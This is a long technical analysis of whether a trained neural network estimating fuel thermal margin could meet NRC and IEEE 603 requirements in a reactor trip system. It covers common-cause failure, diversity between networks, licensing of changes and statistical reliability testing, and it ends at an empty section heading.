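The network can easily meet Clause 5.2, which requires a protective action to continue to completion once it starts. In the EPR simulation, the fuel's margin began to recover soon after the rods started to fall. An accurate network would report the improvement, and its division would no longer have grounds to vote for a trip. Designers can put a conventional latch after the vote to hold the trip signal, so the network does not have to store it. NRC reviewers look for such "seal-in" features in the logic diagrams.

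Under Clause 5.6, redundant divisions must be independent of each other, of the effects of the accident they respond to, and of systems outside the safety class. For digital links, NRC staff add that no division should be able to send software instructions to another division's safety processor unless all the safety functions on that processor are bypassed or out of service. They also say the links should have enough capacity to avoid congestion and should carry messages directly from sender to receiver.

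A frozen network meets these criteria if its designers build the links properly, since four copies that never exchange weights are as independent in their wiring and communications as any other software. If the network keeps learning and each division learns separately from its own sensors, the divisions become four different programs, each needing its own verification. If the divisions share what they learn, one sends new weights to another. Even if weights are classed as data, they determine what the network does as fully as instructions determine what an ordinary program does, so the reason for restricting instructions sent between divisions also applies to weights.

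### Testing, calibration and access

Clause 5.7 requires designers to provide for testing and calibrating safety equipment. General Design Criterion 21 also requires that operators be able to test the protection system, including one channel at a time, while the reactor is running. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.118 covers periodic testing in more detail.

A frozen network would be easy to test periodically. Technicians could store several hundred sets of readings with the network's estimates at acceptance, then feed the same readings to each division at intervals and check that the estimates matched to the last digit. Any difference would mean that something had broken or changed. The draft of Regulatory Guide 1.152 allows automatic self-diagnostics to replace some manual tests if they meet the same acceptance criteria, and this test might qualify. But because it compares the network only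 with its own earlier estimates, it would not detect an error present at installation, such as a wrong estimate for a seized pump.

A trained network is harder to calibrate than a conventional program. In a conventional program, an engineer can find and adjust the constant that converts a voltage into a flow, but none of the network's weights represents such a conversion. Technicians would have to calibrate the sensors that feed the network or apply a correction to its output.

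Operators of most pressurized water reactors replace part of the fuel every eighteen months to two years, and the new arrangement changes the pattern of power in the core. Engineers can update the constants in a conventional calculation, but the developers of a network would have to train it on every arrangement the owner might use, give it the arrangement as an input, or retrain it after each refuelling. Retraining could change every weight, so most of the verification would have to start again. A network described as "unchanged in service" might therefore stay unchanged for only one fuel cycle.

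Clause 5.9 requires control of access to safety equipment. Following IEEE 7-4.3.2, the draft guide calls for a secure environment during development and operation, and for an assessment of vulnerabilities. It also calls for owners to receive, store and test devices in a secure place before installing them. These measures address mistakes and unintended access, while a separate rule, 10 CFR 73.54, covers deliberate cyberattacks. A frozen network can meet these requirements, but its developers would have to protect the training data as carefully as the software, because someone could change the trip without touching the program by altering a few thousand examples before training.

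An incident at Browns Ferry Unit 2, which Muhlheim and colleagues recount, shows why changes to parameters need the same control as changes to code. On 10 May 1996, staff saved new parameters in the software that controlled the feedwater pumps. This made part of the software restart and demand zero pump speed for a few seconds, which nobody at the plant had known it would do. The water level in the reactor fell, and the protection system, which was separate from the feedwater software, shut the plant down from full power. A learning network inside the protection system would change its own parameters continually, and no separate system would back it up unless the designers provided one.

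### Reliability and setpoints

The ranking methods in 10 CFR 50.69 depend partly on a failure probability that may be unknown for a network. The reliability criterion in IEEE 603, by contrast, requires designers to identify the methods they use to judge reliability and to confirm that they have met any goals they set (clauses 4.9 and 5.15). NRC staff base their acceptance on the standard's other criteria, such as single failure and independence, and do not endorse numerical goals as the sole means of meeting the regulations. Evidence that the network fails less than once in 10,000 demands would add to the staff's confidence, but the developer would still have to meet the rest of the standard.

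The NRC's reason applies to any software. A pump wears out and fails at random, but software running on healthy hardware fails because of a design error, whenever the conditions that expose the error occur. The NRC suggests judging software reliability by evaluating the development process and testing the software over a wide range of inputs. The network should be well suited to this testing because a computer can run it millions of times in a few minutes, although producing the correct answers for comparison takes much longer. The development process is harder to assess because reviewers have far less experience judging whether a training process is good.

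Clause 6.8 covers setpoints, with guidance in Regulatory Guide 1.105. The safety analysis assumes that the trip occurs before some quantity reaches an analytical limit. Engineers set the trip point slightly short of that limit to allow for equipment errors. They usually combine independent random errors as the square root of the sum of their squares, and add systematic errors directly.

Take an illustrative analytical limit of 1.30 for the DNBR. Suppose the sensors can put the estimate off by 3 percent, and the network can add an error of up to 4 percent. If both errors were random, the allowance would be

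√(3² + 4²) = 5 percent

and the setpoint would be 1.30 × 1.05, or about 1.37. But the network's errors are not random. Because it always gives the same output for the same input, it makes the same error every time a given condition occurs. It is safer to add the two figures, which gives an allowance of 7 percent and a setpoint of about 1.39. This costs the plant some operating margin, since the trip would now come while the fuel was further from overheating.

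The 4 percent also has to hold during the accident. Suppose the network overestimates the margin by 12 percent in a condition that its testers missed. When its estimate fell to 1.39, the true ratio would be about 1.24, already below the analytical limit. A setpoint calculation can accommodate even a fairly large error if its maximum is known, but establishing a new maximum depends on how thoroughly the developers can verify the network.

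A frozen network could therefore meet the criteria for single failure, completion of protective action, independence and control of access much as conventional software does. The criteria for quality, integrity, reliability and setpoints would be harder to meet, because each requires at some point checking the network against a statement of what it should do.

### The Oak Ridge review

Muhlheim and four colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote their status report for the US Department of Energy, as part of a project on predictive maintenance for advanced reactors. They reviewed the NRC's regulations and noted where each might apply to AI. They found that the current framework does not explicitly address AI, but that AI in a plant counts as digital instrumentation and control and must meet the same requirements.

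Which rules apply depends on how a plant uses AI. If engineers use AI to calculate how well the emergency cooling works, the rules on safety analysis methods apply. If AI changes the reactor's power, the owner has to consider the rule that licensed operators must be aware of any manipulation of the controls. If AI performs a protection function, it has to meet the requirements for a safety system.

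This last conclusion is correct, but it leaves largely open whether a neural network could meet those requirements. The report's short entry on IEEE 603 stresses that safety systems must be independent of other systems, and connects the standard with classification, quality, control of access and common-cause failure. It does not examine what the quality clause would require of a trained network. That is understandable in a project about maintenance, and the report explains that the work concentrated on uses outside the safety-related class.

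Elsewhere, the researchers give good reasons to expect difficulty. Engineers may not understand what a deep network has learned, so they may not foresee how it will respond to data unlike its training data. The researchers also look at aviation, where a committee of the engineering society SAE International compared existing standards with the way developers build learned components. The main gaps it found included tracing requirements through to the model and finding suitable methods to verify data sets. The same difficulties arise under Clause 5.3.

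SAE's committee has also suggested that certifiers might eventually license autonomous software somewhat as authorities license pilots, through extensive but incomplete demonstrations of knowledge and skill. But examiners can test a pilot on a sample of situations because they know roughly how people carry skills from one situation to another, and they have much less basis for assuming that a network's skills will carry over in the same way.

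Muhlheim and colleagues want an algorithm to explain in plain language what it did and why. IEEE 603 does not require this, and a conventional pump-speed trip does not do it. An explanation might help engineers investigate after a trip, but it would come too late for operators to act on, and it could be fluent even if the estimate was wrong.

### The NRC's gap assessment

The NRC began its own assessment in June 2023 and issued the result in October 2024 as *Regulatory Framework Gap Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications*. The Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation, carried out the work, which covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides.

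The most detailed published summary is in Nuclear Engineering International. The institute's researchers started with the guides, which tend to be more detailed than the regulations. They asked three questions about each guide: whether anyone could use AI within its scope, whether it was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating the AI. They then checked the regulations for conflicts related to the potential gaps they had found. This method is efficient, but it could miss a problem in a regulation that is unrelated to any gap found in the guides.

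They identified potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories.

| Category | Finding |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person performs a task that AI might perform |
| Special computations | Guidance is generally insufficient for evaluating calculations that use AI |
| Preoperational and initial testing | AI in safety systems would need full testing, including tests of malfunctions and fail-safe design |
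| Habitability | If plants ran autonomously, guidance on keeping control rooms fit for people might shift to protecting equipment |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people do this work; this category contains the most guides |
| Software for safety-related uses | Existing guides are adequate for AI, but may need complementary guidance |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals |
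| Training and human factors | It is unclear how operator training should change if AI takes over some of the operators' work |

For a reactor trip, the important categories are special computations, initial testing and safety-related software. The other categories mostly concern work that people now do, which does not include calculating the DNBR during a loss of flow.

The researchers found that the regulations generally do not prescribe how to perform a calculation. The two exceptions are emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (how well the reactor vessel's steel resists cracking), for which the rules call for physics-based models. The fuel-margin network models neither, so these exceptions would not rule it out.

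On a page last reviewed on 5 November 2026, the NRC concludes that the framework is "generally sufficient", though more clarification or guidance may help in some areas. The page uses "super intelligence", or SI, where an older NRC copy has "artificial intelligence" in otherwise matching sentences. The new term covers the same technologies, including ordinary machine learning for inspection planning, and does not refer to systems more capable than people. The NRC's main page on the subject, last reviewed a week earlier, still uses the old term.

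"Generally sufficient" can mean that a framework is flexible enough to allow AI, or that it gives reviewers enough to decide whether a particular AI system is acceptable. The institute's researchers asked about these separately and found that the regulations rarely forbid AI, but the guidance on special computations is not enough to evaluate it. For the fuel-margin network, knowing what evidence reviewers would accept matters much more than being allowed to apply.

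The finding that guides on safety-related software are adequate also deserves some caution. It is true in that the guides do not exclude a network, but the same researchers note that learned systems raise questions about whether the data are sufficient and representative, and about how systematically developers can test the systems. They recommend designs that detect inputs very different from the training data, identify anomalous outputs, and stop errors from spreading. The draft of Regulatory Guide 1.152 contains none of this.

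They also describe the usual check on held-back examples, which tests whether the prediction error is similar to the error on the training data. This is worth doing, but both sets normally come from the same source, so the two errors could be similar even if neither set included a seized pump.

### Calls for specific guidance

The institute made six recommendations. Four of them call for new guidance:

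- data quality
- systematic testing and documentation that cover rare events
- fail-safe design and fault detection in safety systems
- testing and documentation of computations and predictions

The other two are to study what other federal agencies have done and to run a pilot programme. The institute's researchers preferred writing a few general guides on shared problems to adding statements about AI to 71 separate documents.

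Dennis (2025) reported in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that an NRC working group then discussed nine options for responding. The group preferred five forms of guidance, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options included starting a new rulemaking, relying on consensus standards for AI, and leaving everything as it was. One reason to act, according to Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, is that without guidance both the applicant and the evaluator find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete.

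Although the NRC considers the framework generally sufficient, its working group did not want to leave it unchanged. These positions are compatible if the regulations are broad enough but lack guidance on how to meet them. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) similarly reported that Dennis had told an audience the regulations were "fairly flexible enough to adapt", and that the agency was looking at more concise requirements for AI.

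The working group recommended starting with topics where AI was already close to use, such as online monitoring and cybersecurity. This is sensible for an agency with limited staff, but it means the agency would address reactor trip functions late.

Muhlheim and colleagues cite an IEC working group that also wanted further guidance for safety-related uses of AI and considered the regulatory framework not yet established. In a study for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, Canada's nuclear regulator, researchers recorded a concern that industry's interest in AI had outpaced the regulator's ability to set requirements.

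Companies want room to experiment as well as guidance. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* reports that industry representatives asked the NRC to consider regulatory sandboxes for safety-related applications, where a company and the regulator would work through an application together before the company depended on the result. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked for a flexible framework that would encourage innovation while ensuring safety and transparency. A sandbox would suit the fuel-margin network fairly well, because developers could run the network beside a conventional trip without connecting it to the rods, and NRC staff could learn what evidence they needed before anyone relied on its output.

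Muhlheim and colleagues are more cautious about the trip itself. They expect AI to make recommendations at first, and think plants are unlikely to use it directly in safety-related roles at that stage. They also argue that AI should always work alongside a human expert on safety-critical tasks. Taken literally, that principle would keep the network out of the trip, because the trip has to act too fast for anyone to review the network's estimate.

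The principle may be too broad, since conventional trips also act without human review, and designers automated them because people are too slow. Supporters of the principle could reply that people had already reviewed the trips' behavior when they wrote and checked the requirements.

Muhlheim and colleagues also quote a much stronger statement, that "nuclear command-and-control systems" are too critical to leave to algorithms that engineers cannot fully understand. The quotation comes from a book about nuclear weapons and strategic stability, so it is not evidence of expert opinion on reactor protection.

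## Common-cause failure when every division runs the same software or network

Four identical copies of the fuel-margin network can satisfy the single-failure criterion, but any design error in the network is present in every copy from installation. When plant conditions expose the error, it affects all four divisions at the same time.

### Voting with shared failures

Suppose each division fails to vote for a needed trip once in 1,000 demands, so that *p* = 0.001. If the divisions fail independently, the chance that the trip fails under two-out-of-four voting is close to 4*p*³ when *p* is small, or about 4 in a billion here.

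Now suppose that a fraction β of each division's failures has a cause that disables all four at once. The chance becomes roughly

β*p* + 4[(1 − β)*p*]³

With β at 5 percent, the first term is 5 in 100,000. The second is still only a few in a billion, so it hardly matters.

| How the divisions fail | Chance that the trip fails, per demand |
|---|---|
| Independently | About 4 in a billion |
| 5 percent of failures disable all four | About 5 in 100,000 |
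| All four run one network and always fail together | 1 in 1,000 |

If 5 percent of a division's failures are common to all divisions (β = 0.05), the trip is about 12,500 times more likely to fail than if all failures were independent. Adding a fifth or sixth division would not help, because extra divisions reduce only the probability of independent failures. Common and independent failures contribute equally when β is about four in a million, and common failures dominate at higher values.

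A frozen network's errors are not random, so "once in 1,000" means that one demand in 1,000 occurs in conditions where the network overestimates the margin by enough to withhold its vote. The four copies receive slightly different readings because each has its own sensors. The reactor would still trip only if the faulty region were so narrow that ordinary scatter between sensors put at least two divisions outside it. A gap in the training data, such as having no examples of reversed flow, would usually create a much wider faulty region.

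Voting also stops protecting the plant against false trips when the same error occurs in every division at once. If each of four divisions wrongly votes to trip once in 1,000 opportunities, a false trip occurs about six times in a million when the errors are independent, but once in 1,000 when they always occur together.

Conventional digital systems have the same weakness. Zhang, Bao and colleagues point out in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* that most redundant designs use similar platforms or software, so one design flaw could threaten several divisions. But the network's developers have less evidence about where its errors are.

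### The NRC's policy from 1993 to 2023

Regulators worried about common-cause failures before plants had digital protection systems. According to BTP 7-19, the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, asked reactor manufacturers in early 1969 to examine their designs for such failures. The General Design Criteria of 1971 listed "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that still needed work. Criterion 22 calls for diversity in protection systems to the extent practical. Diversity means using different designs, technologies or measurements so that one defect does not disable all the redundant elements.

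The NRC's policy for digital systems dates from 21 July 1993, when the Commission approved a modified version of a position its staff had proposed for new water-cooled reactors in the paper SECY-93-087. The Commission decided that common-cause failures from hidden defects in digital systems were beyond design basis events. Applicants could therefore analyse them with realistic assumptions, which the NRC calls best-estimate methods, instead of the usual pessimistic ones.

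The 1993 policy had four points. Under the first two, quoted in NRC slides, applicants had to assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity and analyse each postulated failure for each event in the accident analysis. The third called for a diverse means of protection if a common-cause failure could disable a safety function. The fourth called for independent displays and manual controls in the control room.

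In August 2022 the NRC's executive director for operations proposed letting applicants use risk-informed approaches, including to justify having no diverse automatic actuation (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). A flowchart in the NRC's *Proposed Expanded Policy for Digital I&C CCFs* shows the new path beside the existing one, and anything acceptable under the existing policy would remain acceptable.

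The Commission agreed, with edits, on 25 May 2023. Its instruction to the staff is SRM-SECY-22-0076, and Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, circulated the revised text. It requires the following:

1. The applicant assesses the plant's defence in depth and diversity, in depth proportionate to the risk significance of the digital system.
2. The applicant analyses each postulated common-cause failure by best-estimate methods, a risk-informed approach, or both.
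3. The assessment shows that each failure is reasonably prevented or mitigated, or is not risk significant. If a failure is risk significant and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate, the plant must have a diverse means of protection.
4. The control room has independent and diverse displays and controls for the most important safety functions, unless the applicant proposes another approach with a commensurate level of safety.

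The Commission told its staff to apply the policy whatever licensing route an applicant uses. So a developer who chose Part 53 to avoid IEEE 603 would probably still have to satisfy these four points.

The policy does not mention machine learning. Its third point is the most useful for the fuel-margin network because it lets a developer offer something other than a second, different trip. However, the developer must justify that substitute more thoroughly as the risk significance of the failure rises.

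### A defence-in-depth and diversity assessment

Revision 9 of BTP 7-19 tells NRC staff how to review these assessments. It puts reactor trip in the highest of three grades, so a network that could trip the reactor would need a detailed assessment.

Engineers begin by looking for vulnerabilities, and they may represent the system as blocks to do so. A block is a piece of equipment or software whose internal failures can credibly be assumed not to spread outside it. If several functions use the same block, one defect in it can disable all of them. The network's program and weights would be one such block, repeated in every division. Reviewers may assume that a different block works as designed while this one fails.

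The applicant can then try to eliminate the failure from further consideration. One accepted way is to test every possible combination and sequence of inputs, including analogue inputs across and beyond their entire operating range, and confirm that every output is correct. The tests must also exercise every logic path the program can execute.

The fuel-margin network easily meets the criterion for logic paths because it performs the same arithmetic for every input. It has no memory of earlier readings, so the order of inputs does not affect its output. But it fails the criterion for input combinations because there are too many to test. If each of its six inputs can take 4,096 values, there are about 4.7 × 10²¹ combinations, which would take roughly 150 million years to test at a million per second. Most conventional digital systems also fail this criterion, and the NRC acknowledges that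 only a few relatively simple designs can be fully tested.

A second way to address common-cause failure is to use diverse designs within the digital system, though diversity is harder to judge when both designs are neural networks. Applicants may also propose a measure not described in the guidance if they explain which causes of failure it addresses and how they will demonstrate that it works. The NRC's example is an independent watchdog timer, which would not detect a wrong margin calculated by a processor that is running normally. A trip network could not rely on the qualitative argument allowed for systems in the two lower grades.

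If a common-cause failure remains possible, analysts assume it happens during each event in the accident analysis and calculate how the plant would respond. They need not add a second, unrelated accident. For an expected disturbance, the radiation release must stay within 10 percent of the applicable dose guideline, and the coolant pressure boundary must remain intact. For a rarer accident, the release may reach the full guideline, but both the pressure boundary and the containment must remain intact.

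The common-cause criteria are looser than the limits for the trip itself. For a complete loss of flow in the EPR, the designers had to show that the trip would prevent fuel damage. Under the common-cause criteria, some fuel rods could fail if the doses stayed low enough and the pressure boundary held, so a slower backup might be acceptable.

Analysts must also consider spurious operation, in which a defect starts unneeded equipment. They treat this as the initiating fault and do not combine it with another accident. BTP 7-19 warns that a partial start with a false indication of success can be worse than a complete failure, because operators may take longer to understand it. The network could create a similar problem if the same wrong estimate prevented the trip and made the margin look healthy to operators.

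The risk-informed path replaces some of this with a calculation. In the simplest version, analysts set the probability of the common-cause failure to 1 and calculate how much the plant's risk rises. The failure is not risk significant if core damage frequency rises by less than one in a million per year and the frequency of a large early release rises by less than one in ten million per year.

At the earlier illustrative plant, where other trips cover most faults, a network that always failed would raise the core damage frequency by eight in a million per year, which is eight times the limit. This calculation does not require an estimate of the network's reliability.

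Analysts may instead use a conservative probability below 1 if they can defend it. On the core damage figure alone, this network would pass at any probability below 0.125, or one failure in eight demands. The network is supposed to be far more reliable than that, but if it always gets an unfamiliar accident wrong, even one in eight is too low for that accident. The applicant must also show adequate defence in depth for the chosen probability and examine how the assumption affects the uncertainty of the risk assessment.

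If a common-cause failure is not risk significant, the NRC accepts standard design, verification and validation as sufficient protection against it. This is a substantial concession for conventional software, but it would help a neural network less, because verification is the step its developers have most trouble completing.

### Clause 5.16 of IEEE 603-2018

The 1991 edition of IEEE 603 has no separate clause on common-cause failure. The 2018 edition adds Clause 5.16, which first requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat the safety system's function, then describes ways to do so. The clause's last paragraph concerns failures with low consequences or very low likelihood.

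If the NRC adopts the 2018 edition as proposed, only the first sentence of the clause will bind applicants. The agency says it would treat the rest as guidance because the clause's list of methods is not comprehensive and lacks the risk-informed options that the Commission approved in 2023. If the whole clause were binding, an applicant using one of those options might need a separate authorization to depart from the standard.

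The agency broadly agrees with the clause's last paragraph. Low consequences or a very low likelihood can support a design, but only as part of a plant-specific case that also considers other factors.

At a February 2025 meeting, before the proposal came out, the chairman, Thomas Roberts, raised for discussion whether what remained after the exclusion was adequate (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital I&C Subcommittee*, 2025). The binding sentence specifies what designers must deal with but leaves the method open. This is reasonable if the Commission's policy and BTP 7-19 supply the detail, as they now do, but the NRC can change both more easily than it can change a regulation.

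Clause 5.16 applies to any source of common-cause failure, not just software. It can naturally be read to include a faulty simulation or an unrepresentative training set that affects every network built from it. This is an inference, since the NRC's proposal does not discuss learned components.

Owners of older plants would still have to address common-cause failure if they kept IEEE 279. At the February 2025 meeting, Samir Darbali, an agency instrumentation specialist, said reviewers would have to follow Commission policy as well as check the plant's licensing basis. He added that vendors typically write their applications to IEEE 603 anyway.

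### Would different networks count as diverse?

A developer might try to solve the problem by training two networks, A and B. Suppose divisions 1 and 2 run A, divisions 3 and 4 run B, and each network misses one demand in 1,000. If A misses an accident, divisions 3 and 4 can still supply the two votes required. If the networks' errors are independent, both will miss the same accident about once in a million demands.

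When division 4 is out of service for maintenance, this arrangement no longer protects against an error in A, because only one working vote remains and the trip fails. The chance of failure then returns to about one in 1,000. The developer could avoid this by running both networks in every division and having each division vote to trip if either network calls for it. This would cause more false trips, because either network could then shut down a healthy plant by itself.

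Both arrangements depend on how often the networks are wrong together:

P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong when A is wrong)

Suppose networks A and B each fail in 1 of every 1,000 demands. If B also fails in 30 percent of the cases where A fails, both fail in 3 demands per 10,000. Adding B then reduces the failure rate by a factor of about three, compared with 1,000 if the failures were independent.

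Separately written versions of conventional software can fail on the same inputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were individually reliable, and six never failed. Yet more than one version failed on 1,255 of the cases, and eight versions failed on each of two cases. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Although the programmers had worked separately, some inputs were harder to handle correctly.

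Neural networks show a similar pattern. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), measured whether image classifiers made mistakes on the same pictures. They used a score that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two classifiers agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Independent errors would give a score of 0, and a score of 1 means the errors always coincide. Networks with very different architectures agreed with one another well above chance, while networks and people agreed only slightly above chance.

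*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2022), by Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, compared image classifiers of similar accuracy and found that their errors overlapped less as their training methods diverged. Changing the training objective or data set reduced this overlap more than changing the starting weights. Combining two dissimilar models, each about 76.5 percent accurate, raised accuracy to 83.4 percent. Developers can therefore build diverse networks, but they gain little diversity by rerunning the same training program.

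These experiments used pictures, and a network that estimates DNBR from six readings might behave differently. The likely sources of shared error are still fairly clear:

| What differs between the networks | Errors that could still coincide |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | Errors from the simulation, missing accidents, and much of the architecture's behaviour between examples |
| Architecture as well | Errors from the simulation and missing accidents |
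| Training examples as well, from the same simulation | Errors from the simulation, and accidents that neither team thought to include |
| Simulation as well | Errors in measurements or physical assumptions that both simulations use |

Even the last row does not guarantee independence, because two simulations may use critical heat flux formulas fitted to some of the same measurements. Two networks that take the same six quantities as inputs would also fail to detect the same dropped control rod if it hardly changed those quantities.

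BTP 7-19 supports a strict view of diversity. Diverse parts of a system may not share power supplies, memory or communications modules whose failure could defeat the safety function, or engineering tools whose failure could affect both parts. The training program and the simulation are arguably engineering tools. On that reading, networks that differ only in their starting weights would not qualify as diverse, and networks with different architectures but the same simulation would be doubtful. The NRC has not published a decision on whether such networks qualify.

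Developers could measure the overlap by running both networks on the same simulated accidents and counting the cases where both overestimate the margin by more than the setpoint allows. If each network errs once in 1,000 cases, a million cases would contain about 1,000 errors by each, enough for a useful estimate of how often they coincide. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of accident in the test. It would also miss every error in the simulation itself, because the testers would treat the simulation's results as correct.

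The NRC has published a method for calculating a numerical diversity score for conventional systems, but BTP 7-19 says that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it should not be the sole basis for accepting a design.

### A conventional backup trip

The simpler remedy is a trip that does not use a network, such as the pump-speed trip. It has no training data, and it would detect a loss of flow even if every copy of the network reported a comfortable margin. Engineers use simulations to help choose its setpoint, so some dependence remains, but they can examine one number far more easily than 4,673 weights.

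The NRC lets applicants use an existing system, a new one, or manual action as the diverse means. The equipment need not be safety-related if it is good enough to work reliably in the conditions of the event. Applicants could use the equipment that plants already have for a transient without scram, in which the normal trip fails. They must show that this equipment does not share the network's vulnerability and that it responds to the same events. Under 10 CFR 50.62, all pressurized water reactors need diverse equipment to start auxiliary feedwater and trip the turbine, but only some designs need a separate system for inserting the rods.

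Manual action is too slow for the complete loss of flow, but it might work for a slower event if a human factors evaluation shows that operators can act reliably in time. They would need indications independent of the network. Ordinary displays of flow, temperature and pressure could meet the fourth point of the policy, but a screen showing the network's own estimate would not.

If a conventional trip can protect the plant without the network, the network's benefit is probably operating margin. The network could act as the main trip, with a setpoint close to the real limit, while the conventional trip had a setpoint further out and acted only if the network failed. Because analysts may judge the backup by realistic assumptions and looser limits, it would not have to interfere with normal operation. This arrangement limits the harm from the network's errors, provided the backup covers every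 event in which the plant relies on the network.

The network could also serve as the diverse backup to a conventional digital trip. BTP 7-19 puts systems that plants rely on for diversity in its middle grade, so the network might need less evidence than it would as the main trip. But if its developers trained it on the outputs of the conventional DNBR calculation, it would reproduce that calculation's mistakes when the plant needed the backup.

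### Changes without prior approval

Before installing any of this at an operating plant, the owner would evaluate the change against the eight criteria of 10 CFR 50.59, and would need a licence amendment if it met any one of them. The most relevant criteria for a digital trip are whether the change would

- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident or the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions
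- create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from those already analysed
- depart from an approved method of evaluation used in the safety analysis

Identical software can meet the second of these. The old analysis may assume that one analogue channel fails and the others work, but a defect in the shared software could disable all four.

In 2018 the NRC explained how owners could deal with this problem in Supplement 1 to its notice RIS 2002-22. The NRC's *Clarification on Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance* (2018) covers the supplement's release. Owners may argue qualitatively that the likelihood of a common-cause failure is "sufficiently low", meaning much lower than that of the failures the plant's safety analysis already considers. They base this argument on the same factors as the qualitative argument in BTP 7-19 and support it with failure analyses.

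Many readers understood the NRC's guidance on licensing digital upgrades to exclude replacements of the reactor protection system. The NRC published a draft revision on 20 November 2026 to correct that impression, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The draft removes the language that seemed to bar such changes under 50.59 and clarifies that the qualitative assessment is meant to address software common-cause failure. It also encourages owners to use the latest applicable guidance, which matters because the industry report behind the original notice dates from 2001. Comments are due 30 days after publication.

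The revision could be important for conventional digital upgrades, because an owner who can show that a well-understood protection system is very unlikely to fail in all divisions might install it without waiting for an amendment. This is in some tension with BTP 7-19, which does not accept a qualitative assessment alone for a system of high safety significance. BTP 7-19 guides the NRC's review of applications, while the RIS helps owners decide whether they need to apply. Even so, it would be odd if an owner could avoid a review by using an argument that the NRC would reject during one.

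The draft would probably do little to help an owner put a fuel-margin network in the trip path, because it removes a perceived barrier but leaves the criteria of 50.59 in place. A new network has no operating experience in the role, and its design process has no long record in nuclear protection. An owner would therefore struggle to show that errors shared by every copy of the network were much less likely than ordinary equipment failures. A simple conventional backup would strengthen the case, but the owner would still have to analyse what happens when the network fails and the backup acts.

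Rule changes that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would amend 50.59 to let owners use quantitative risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency or in the likelihood of a malfunction. This might help an owner whose risk assessment shows that other trips cover nearly every fault. But the option would apply only to those two criteria. A common-cause failure that produced a result outside the existing analysis could still require a license amendment, however small the calculated risk. The owner would also need a defensible failure probability for the network, or a calculation that assumed it always failed.

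Some newer plants may use a different test. The NRC (2026) has endorsed NEI 22-05, with clarifications, as a risk-informed alternative to the 50.59 criteria for evaluating changes, intended for plants licensed under NEI 18-04. Using it would raise the same questions about the network's failure probability.

The July proposal would also let owners change their methods of safety analysis without NRC review in cases that now need it, if they adopt an acceptable programme for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Owners might therefore use a learned model of critical heat flux in a plant's safety analysis before they use a neural network in its trip system. If an owner used the same model for both, or trained the trip network on that model's outputs, one error could make the trip act too late and also make the analysis show that it had acted in time.

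## What testing, proof and runtime checks can show about a learned function

The fuel-margin network has no complete written requirement, so its developers would have to persuade reviewers with other kinds of evidence. They could test it on thousands of simulated accidents, attach an uncertainty to each estimate, prove mathematical properties of the network, or install a simple check beside it in the plant. Of these methods, statistical testing has the longest record in reactor protection.

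### Counting failure-free tests

Suppose the network fails on each demand with an unknown probability *p*, and that no test affects another. It then passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers choose *n* so that a network with an unacceptable *p* would probably fail at least once. For a confidence level *C*, they need

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and solving for the smallest *n* gives

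*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Every test must pass. A target ten times stricter requires about ten times as many tests. The last row is realistic. An older report by STUK, Finland's nuclear safety authority, quotes a national requirement that a reactor's emergency shutdown fail less than once in 100,000 demands, "with a good confidence".

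The 95 percent figure means that if *p* were at the target or worse, the network would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test. It does not mean that *p* has a 95 percent chance of being below the target. The difference matters because developers can easily train many networks. Suppose they train 20, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 demands, and give each its own set of 2,995 tests. The chance that at least one passes every test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Reviewers who saw only that network would overestimate its reliability, so they would need to know how many others the developers had tried.

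*Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software* describes a precedent from the assessment of a reactor's software-based primary protection system. The utility volunteered a statistical demonstration that the system met its design requirement of one failure in 1,000 demands, but the licensing rested on qualitative arguments. NRC staff likewise do not accept a reliability figure as sufficient by itself under IEEE 603.

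A backup system that uses different technology can lower the reliability that tests must demonstrate. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a British parliamentary answer about the reactor, designers planned a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary system without computers. The nuclear inspectorate would not let the primary system's software operate until the plant's operator had made an acceptable safety case. With such a backup, one failure in 1,000 demands may be good enough for the software, whereas a trip with no backup might need a far lower failure rate.

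If a test fails, the testers could leave the network unchanged and continue, but with only one failure they would need about 4,740 tests in total to support the same claim at 95 percent confidence. They should also have decided to allow for a failure before testing began. More likely, the developers would retrain the network and restart the count with new tests, because the old tests would no longer be a fair sample once they had been used to improve the network.

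### Where the test conditions come from

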